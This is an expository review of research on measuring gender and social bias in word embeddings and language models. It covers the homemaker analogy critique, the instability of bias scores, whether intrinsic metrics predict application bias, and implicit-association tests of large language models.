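Zhang and colleagues start from the sum B − A + C, which is used to solve "A is to B as C is to X". When C is close to A, the two nearly cancel and the sum is close to B. In the Google News vectors, "man" and "woman" have a cosine of 0.77, and each is the other's nearest neighbour. The answer should therefore be a word similar to "computer programmer", and "homemaker" is one, with a cosine of 0.50. They also found that "man is to apple as woman is to X" gives "apples", which has nothing to do with gender. They ran the same query with the first word of each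 of 550 pairs from the standard test set that were unrelated to gender, and 22% of the answers were the second word of the pair. For plurals, the figure was 76%.

This is a good reason not to assume that every answer to a man–woman query is about gender. But it does not explain why the answer was "homemaker" rather than another word close to "computer programmer".

The vectors for "man" and "woman" are too far apart to cancel. If both have length one, their cosine of 0.77 gives a difference of length 0.68, about two-thirds the length of either vector. Contrary to suggestions by Rogers and colleagues and by Schluter, Fournier and colleagues had argued that the difference an analogy query adds to the starting word is generally not small. The starting word is still the nearest match because adding the difference usually leads to a point with no other words nearby.

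The figures that Zhang and colleagues report allow a calculation they did not make, of how hard it is for "homemaker" to beat "computer programmer" when both are allowed. Write m, w, p and h for the vectors of "man", "woman", "computer programmer" and "homemaker", all of length one. "Homemaker" wins if it is closer to p − m + w than p is:

h · (p − m + w) > p · (p − m + w)

Since p · p = 1 and h · p = 0.50, this becomes:

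(h − p) · (w − m) > 0.50

The length of h − p is √(2 − 2 × 0.50) = 1, and the length of w − m is √(2 − 2 × 0.77) ≈ 0.68. Dividing by both lengths gives:

cos(h − p, w − m) > 0.50 / 0.68 ≈ 0.74

So the step from "computer programmer" to "homemaker" would have to align with the step from "man" to "woman" at a cosine above about 0.74. This threshold is very high. Zhang and colleagues compared the ten base pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used to define gender, such as she–he and mother–father, and found that the differences between the words in each pair had an average cosine of only 0.5 with one another. (For random words the average was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09.) "Homemaker" and "computer programmer" differ in many ways besides gender, so even a strong stereotype would be unlikely to raise the cosine to 0.74.

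Words closer to the starting word need less alignment. At a cosine of 0.80 with the starting word, about 0.47 is enough. This may be why unrestricted queries sometimes find the right gendered word. In the preprint, Nissim and colleagues got "granddaughter" for "brother is to sister as grandson is to X". But accuracy still fell from 85% to 33% in the test set's family category, which consists of pairs like "boy" and "girl", when they lifted the rule. Getting "doctor" from an unrestricted query therefore doesn't prove that the embedding is fair.

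The usual rule excludes "computer programmer" and picks the word with the highest score, which adds the word's similarity to "computer programmer" to how much closer it is to "woman" than to "man". Similarity alone would pick "homemaker" only if it were the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer", which Zhang and colleagues do not show. If another occupation had a cosine of 0.60 with "computer programmer", for example, "homemaker" could score higher only if its difference in closeness to "woman" and "man" were at least 0.10 greater.

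The best evidence on this comes from the preprint, where Nissim and colleagues ran the doctor query in both directions and printed the ten highest-ranked answers:

| Query | Answers, in order |
|---|---|
| man : doctor :: woman : X | doctor, gynecologist, nurse, doctors, physician, pediatrician, nurse practitioner, obstetrician, ob gyn, midwife |
| woman : doctor :: man : X | doctor, physician, doctors, surgeon, dentist, cardiologist, neurologist, neurosurgeon, urologist, Doctor |

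If only similarity to "doctor" mattered, the two lists would be nearly the same, but they share only "doctor", "doctors" and "physician". Similarity explains why all the answers are medical, while the difference between "man" and "woman" explains why one list has nurses and midwives and the other has surgeons. Part of the difference between the lists may again come from the sex of the patients, since "urologist" appears only in the second list, but that explanation is less plausible for "neurosurgeon".

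Zhang and colleagues suggested that the similarity between "homemaker" and "computer programmer" might be noise, because the two terms have no obvious relationship and neither is common. However, by their own figures, random word pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so this pair's similarity of 0.50 is more than three standard deviations above average. Both terms also name occupations, and newspapers probably use them in similar sentences.

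They raised a similar objection to the formula of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which they said just returns pairs of similar words. They also misstated the threshold, saying the two words must be exactly 1 apart, when the rule is at most 1. More importantly, the formula ranks the eligible pairs by direction, so similarity cannot explain why sewing–carpentry ranked near the top and many other pairs of similar words did not.

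### Bias scores that change with the base pair

The other half of the paper by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing, and it reaches well beyond analogies. They took four ways of scoring a word's gender bias and checked whether the scores survived a change of base pair. The four were projection on the gender direction, the word score from WEAT, RIPA, and the neighbour-based measure of Gonen and Goldberg. With one base pair and vectors of length one, the first two are identical. They scored 320 professions with each of the ten base pairs:

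| Measure | Agreement on male or female | Same direction for all ten pairs | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection and WEAT word score | 0.45 | about a quarter of professions | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | about a quarter | 66% |
| Neighbour-based | 0.29 | under 15% | 71% |

The agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) is 1 if all ten pairs agree on whether each profession is male or female, and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. RIPA rated "surgeon" male with she–he and female with woman–man. When Zhang and colleagues replaced man–woman with king–queen, 91 of the 320 professions switched gender under RIPA, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had given this swap as an example of a change that should not matter.

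Small changes to the word itself had similar effects. With she–he as the base pair, projection rated "surgeon" male and "surgeons" female. The measures also did badly where the right answer was known. On 13 pairs of animal names such as "hen" and "rooster", average agreement with the animal's actual sex was 0.42 for projection, 0.35 for RIPA and 0.15 for the neighbour-based measure. With woman–man as the base pair, the neighbour-based measure rated "bull" female. On 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory had classed as masculine or feminine, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", agreement was below 0.2 for every measure.

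Many professions have scores near zero, where a tiny change is enough to switch sides, but about two-thirds of the changes were large compared with the spread of scores across the vocabulary (last column of the table). A more serious problem is that some of the pairs are poor choices. "Mary" and "John" are not opposites, and "guy" often refers to people of any gender. Zhang and colleagues also tested each pair only on its own. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on any score based on one pair, including the she–he ranking of occupations in the 2016 paper. The results do not show how stable a direction would be if it were drawn from all ten pairs, as in that paper's main measurements.

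### What later papers take the critique to show

Researchers have cited "Fair Is Better than Sensational" for claims of quite different strength. The narrowest is that the code contains a rule many users do not know about. Huber used it for this, as do Zhang and colleagues when they explain analogy queries. Zhang and colleagues add that the rule artificially increases the perception of bias, which is a fair summary. Fournier and colleagues cite the paper for a broader claim, that analogies are a poor tool for studying bias. Nissim and colleagues would accept both claims.

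The third use is more doubtful. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues write that people often assume that bias measures pick up social stereotypes from the training text, and therefore that biased embeddings can perpetuate harm. They say this "has not been conclusively established" and cite three 2019 papers: the preprint of the analogy critique, "Lipstick on a Pig", and the paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues. This is defensible as a statement about measures, but as a statement about embeddings it is close to the opposite of what the preprint says. Nissim and colleagues had warned against that reading in their introduction, and Gonen and Goldberg had argued that embeddings contained more bias than the usual measures could detect. Zhang and colleagues later say they are not arguing that embeddings are free of bias, but a reader who stopped at the introduction could misunderstand all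 three papers.

Surveys now routinely cover the problems with 3CosAdd. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), for example, notes that the method often predicts one of the words in the question and works less well when the words are far apart.

The homemaker analogy still appears in later work. Sugino and Itoh (2025), in *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding*, describe a tool that lets users choose how much of the gender direction to remove from Japanese word vectors. To explain why users might want to remove it, they print "homemaker ≈ computer programmer − man + woman" beneath the equation for "queen". Their tool does not depend on this example. But if the equation is read as a claim about which word lies closest to the sum, it is false for the Google News vectors that made it famous, because the closest word is "computer programmer".

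## Whether bias scores for word vectors predict bias in applications

Analogy queries, WEAT and RIPA all measure bias in the vectors themselves. People worry about biased vectors mainly because other software uses them, and research on debiasing assumed that an embedding with a better score would make that software fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no earlier research confirming this assumption.

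### The nurse and the farmer

One of their examples is the sentence "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." The person screaming is presumably the patient, so "she" is the farmer. A program that picks the farmer when the pronoun is "he" but the nurse when it is "she" makes more mistakes about women in jobs that people associate with men. An extrinsic metric measures this kind of gap by comparing how well a system performs its task for different groups. An intrinsic metric uses only the model's internal representations. WEAT, for example, can show that male words lie closer to career words than female words do, without using any sentences or task.

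The task in the example, working out whom a pronoun refers to, is called coreference resolution. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also studied hate-speech detection, where a system can fail a group through low recall, meaning it misses much of the abuse aimed at that group, or low precision, meaning many of the messages it flags are harmless.

### Embeddings made more and less biased on purpose

To test whether the two kinds of metric move together, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained many word2vec and fastText embeddings with different amounts of bias (fastText also builds a word's vector from fragments of its spelling). They varied the bias in two ways. One method removed sentences from the training text, such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to lower the bias or "He was a talented housekeeper" to raise it. The other changed the finished vectors, moving "she" away from "housekeeper"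 or towards it. They avoided the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues because, given Gonen and Goldberg's clustering results, they expected it to improve WEAT scores without affecting bias in applications.

After each change they computed WEAT again, trained a new system on the altered vectors and measured its gaps in precision and recall. For coreference they used WinoBias, a test set of sentences like the one about the farmer. For hate speech they used English and Spanish tweets, and in Spanish they looked at hostility to migrants as well as to women. They plotted the results and described the correlations in words:

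| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | moderate positive, for precision and recall | none |
| English hate speech, gender | none overall | none overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | none | moderate negative, for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | negative, for precision, in some conditions | positive, for recall, only when the text was changed |

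Although English hate speech detection showed no correlation overall, the correlation for recall was positive when the researchers had altered the vectors and negative when they had altered the text. A developer who relied on WEAT could therefore have improved the score while making the detector less fair.

With the unaltered English embeddings, the choice of algorithm also reversed the gender gap in the detector's precision. With fastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With word2vec vectors trained on the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men.

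The Spanish results are less certain. There were fewer data points, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to write a new Spanish version of WEAT because nearly all the science and art nouns in the existing one are grammatically feminine. They also tested only systems that classify text, not systems that generate it. They concluded that WEAT is still useful for studying bias in human writing, but that developers should test their applications directly.

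*Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP* (Cheng, Ge and Liu, 2022) describes a study by Prost and colleagues in which debiasing word embeddings made a toxic-comment detector more biased.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite "Lipstick on a Pig" and the paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues, but not "Fair Is Better than Sensational". They doubted that bias scores for word vectors predict bias in applications, partly because of earlier evidence that other tests of word vectors, including analogies, were poor predictors of performance in applications.

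### A second look with matching words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, thought the correlation might be missing because the metrics tested different gender stereotypes. One of the WEAT tests in the earlier study compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about jobs, and an embedding could have one stereotype without the other. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had considered WinoBias as close a match to WEAT as possible because both use career words, but those in WEAT are words such as "salary", "office" and "executive", while those in WinoBias are occupations such as "physician" and "secretary".

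Katô and Miyao therefore took the words for WEAT from the data of each task. For coreference these were the WinoBias occupations, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech they picked words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of the groups they were comparing. They generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and computed rank correlations between WEAT and the gaps in precision, recall and F1 (a combination of the two):

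| Words used for WEAT | Coreference, gender | Hate speech, gender | Hate speech, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the task's data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.23 to 0.24 |
| Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, this largely counters the earlier finding. The vectors do affect how the system treats "she" and "he", and WEAT can track the effect if it uses the right words.

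But the correlation may be largely due to the design of the experiment. Katô and Miyao also used the matched words, together with their near neighbours, to decide which vectors to alter. Moving "she" away from "physician" has to change a WEAT score based on those two words, and it is not very surprising that a coreference test based on them changes as well. The two rows of the table also describe different sets of embeddings, since Katô and Miyao used the WEAT lists to alter the vectors for the second row. We cannot tell from this result whether matched WEAT scores could rank embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text.

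A developer needs the application's test data to find the matching words, and anyone with that data can test the application directly. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT as a substitute for such a test. When the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, perhaps because it had learned some of its bias from its own training data.

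Hate speech is harder to explain. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word does not make a tweet hateful, so a score based on single words misses what the detector responds to. They also say that precision and recall should move in opposite directions. If the vectors link African-American English to hateful words, the detector will flag more tweets written in it. It will then catch more of the real hate speech in those tweets but also flag more harmless ones, so F1 may hardly change. They thought their results fitted this prediction poorly because the correlations were small. Yet with the matched words, all eight correlations for precision and recall had the predicted sign. Only one was statistically significant, so they only hint at a real effect that does not show up in F1.

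### How much chance there is in a bias score

A bias score also needs a margin of error. Zhang and colleagues had shown how much the result can depend on the base pair. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) asked how often WEAT would indicate bias in data that had none.

They simulated two lists of eight words and drew every distance to the attribute words from the same distribution, so any difference between the lists was due to chance. One simulated sample had an effect size of 1.27, which looks large. They reported that about 38% of 10,000 unbiased samples had a score at least as extreme.

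The figure of 38% does not seem to fit the formula for WEAT. If sixteen scores come from one distribution and eight go into each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5 times that of the scores. WEAT divides this difference by the standard deviation of the scores, so the effect size has a standard deviation of about 0.5. A value of 1.27 is about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, and values at least that far from zero should occur in roughly 1% of samples. The paper's own test of the example gave a low p-value, which is consistent with this calculation. Real word lists may produce more false alarms than the simulation should, because the words on a list resemble one another and their distances are not independent. But the 38% is not a good reason to dismiss published WEAT scores of 1.8.

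Their point about the size of the differences is stronger. In the same example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average distance to one set of attributes was 0.005 to 0.061, on a scale from 0 to 2. WEAT divides by the spread of averages, which is small, so a slight difference can produce a high score.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also examined MAC, the score Manzini and colleagues had used to judge their debiasing method. MAC is the average cosine distance between words for social groups and stereotypical words, and a value of 1 supposedly means no bias. For religion, MAC was 0.859 before debiasing and 0.934 after. But nobody had checked how far neutral words lie from words like "muslim" and "church". Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak did, and found that 44% of the similarities to neutral words such as "hamburger" and "puzzle" were further from zero than the average similarity that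 had counted as bias.

They proposed modeling individual distances instead of averages. Their Bayesian model starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. For each group word, it estimates the average distance to stereotypes of that group, stereotypes of other groups, neutral descriptions of people, and unrelated words. For religion, group words were not systematically closer to their own group's stereotypes than to those of other groups in any of three embeddings. In the Reddit embedding, gendered words were about 0.6 from both male and female stereotypes, and about 0.9 from the neutral descriptions and unrelated words. This closeness to stereotypes would count as bias under MAC, even though the estimated distances to a gender's own stereotypes and to the opposite ones differed little.

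Many of the model's ranges were wide because the word lists were short. The lists are often too short to establish a bias, but the embeddings may still be biased. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak did not study analogies, and a footnote refers readers to the analogy critique for objections to analogies.

### Nissim's later work on BERT

By 2020, many researchers had moved from word embeddings to language models such as BERT, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so there is no single vector for "nurse" to put into an analogy query. In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) measured bias in BERT using the fact that it learns by filling in blanks.

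They took their method from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. Take the sentence "He is a kindergarten teacher". BERT gives a probability for "he" when only that word is blank, and another when the profession is blank as well. The score is:

association = ln (probability of "he" with the profession visible / probability of "he" with the profession hidden)

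BERT may favour "he" in any sentence, and the division corrects for this. A positive score therefore means that the profession makes "he" more likely than it would otherwise be.

Bartl and colleagues chose 60 professions from American employment statistics: 20 with almost only men, 20 with almost only women and 20 with about equal numbers. They combined these with 18 words or phrases for people, such as "my mother", in five sentence patterns. They then trained BERT further on Wikipedia passages in which they had swapped the genders, and measured again:

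| Professions | Female words: before | After | Male words: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Mostly women | 0.50 | 0.36 | −0.68 | −0.14 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A score of −0.83 means that naming a mostly male profession cut the probability of a female word by more than half, which is in line with who does these jobs. But naming a profession with similar numbers of men and women also made female words less likely, and the employment figures cannot explain this. The famous analogies had no such figures to be compared with.

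The extra training brought the scores for men and women closer together. However, the passages were already balanced between men and women before the swap, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the swap from that of the extra training.

The method failed in German. Female words scored about 2.1 and male words about 1.4 in all three groups of professions. The score mostly reflects grammar, because German nouns for professions usually have separate forms for men and women.

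Bartl and colleagues did not test whether a lower score makes an application fairer. Kurita and colleagues had reported that their score correlated highly with bias in a system that resolves pronouns. Katô and Miyao later found their high correlations on a similar task.

### Scores for language models that disagree

With BERT, a researcher has to choose a sentence to put the word in and a vector to read out, and both choices affect the bias score. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) tested sentence patterns that researchers had considered nearly meaningless, such as "This is the …". Such patterns should be interchangeable if they add no meaning. But when Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of professions for each gender, different patterns often did not rank the sets similarly. The scores for "There is the …" and "The … is there" even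 had a slight negative correlation, although both patterns use the same words. The results were more stable with the vector of the word itself than with BERT's vector for the whole sentence.

Delobelle and colleagues trained five language models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and compared the gap between men and women with several intrinsic bias metrics. Some metrics correlated strongly with the gap and others much less. But with only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the comparison can't show which metrics to trust. They advised researchers to avoid metrics that depend directly on embeddings and to test for bias in the final task as well.

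### Realistic tests of large language models

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics became less clear with large language models. Some researchers classed the probability of the next word as intrinsic, but one could estimate the same probability by having the model complete a sentence many times and counting the results, which looks like a test of its behaviour. Some extrinsic tests also bear little resemblance to real use. BBQ, a popular set of questions about stereotypes, is formally extrinsic, but few users would ask a model to guess whether an unspecified girl or boy is better at maths.

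Lum and colleagues asked whether what they call "trick tests" predict bias in more realistic tasks. Their trick tests used WinoBias sentences and the probability of male and female words after phrases like "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. The researchers counted the pronouns in texts about 40 occupations and computed three scores: how far the model was from an equal split between men and women, how much it favoured men overall, and how closely it followed stereotypes.

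They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM, all now old models. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on the trick tests by all three scores. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of score and realistic task, while a model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Nine comparisons of three related models are too few to prove that trick tests are useless in general. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a good result for bedtime stories would not have guaranteed one for language exercises.

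Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, were more optimistic about indirect tests. GPT-4 did well on existing benchmarks. When a BBQ question gave too little information, it said so 98% of the time. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, the psychological test behind WEAT, into a written prompt. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to put one of them next to each word in a list. The score is:

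bias = share of Julia's words that are about family + share of Ben's words that are about work − 1

The bias score is 1 if the model's answers always match the stereotype and about 0 if they are unrelated to it. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

They also tested GPT-4's decisions by having it write profiles of Julia and Ben and then choose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Biased answers were less common when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, and always agreed that she should study humanities.

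Bai and colleagues compared the prompt score for GPT-4 with a score based on embeddings. The two scores correlated at 0.36 for single prompts and 0.72 for category averages. The prompt score better predicted decisions, and an increase in it from 0 to 1 multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

However, this comparison favours the prompt score. GPT-4 did the word task and the decision task one after the other in the same prompt, so it may have stayed consistent with its first answer. The embeddings came from a different OpenAI model. The word task also resembles the old analogy queries in that the model has to choose Julia or Ben for "wedding" and cannot answer "neither". Unlike an analogy query, the task can still give an unbiased result overall if the model divides the words without regard to the stereotype.

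Researchers still distinguish between models' explicit statements about stereotypes and the associations that indirect tests find. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the two often differ, and that debiasing aimed at explicit statements may leave the implicit associations unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg made a similar criticism of debiased word vectors in 2019.
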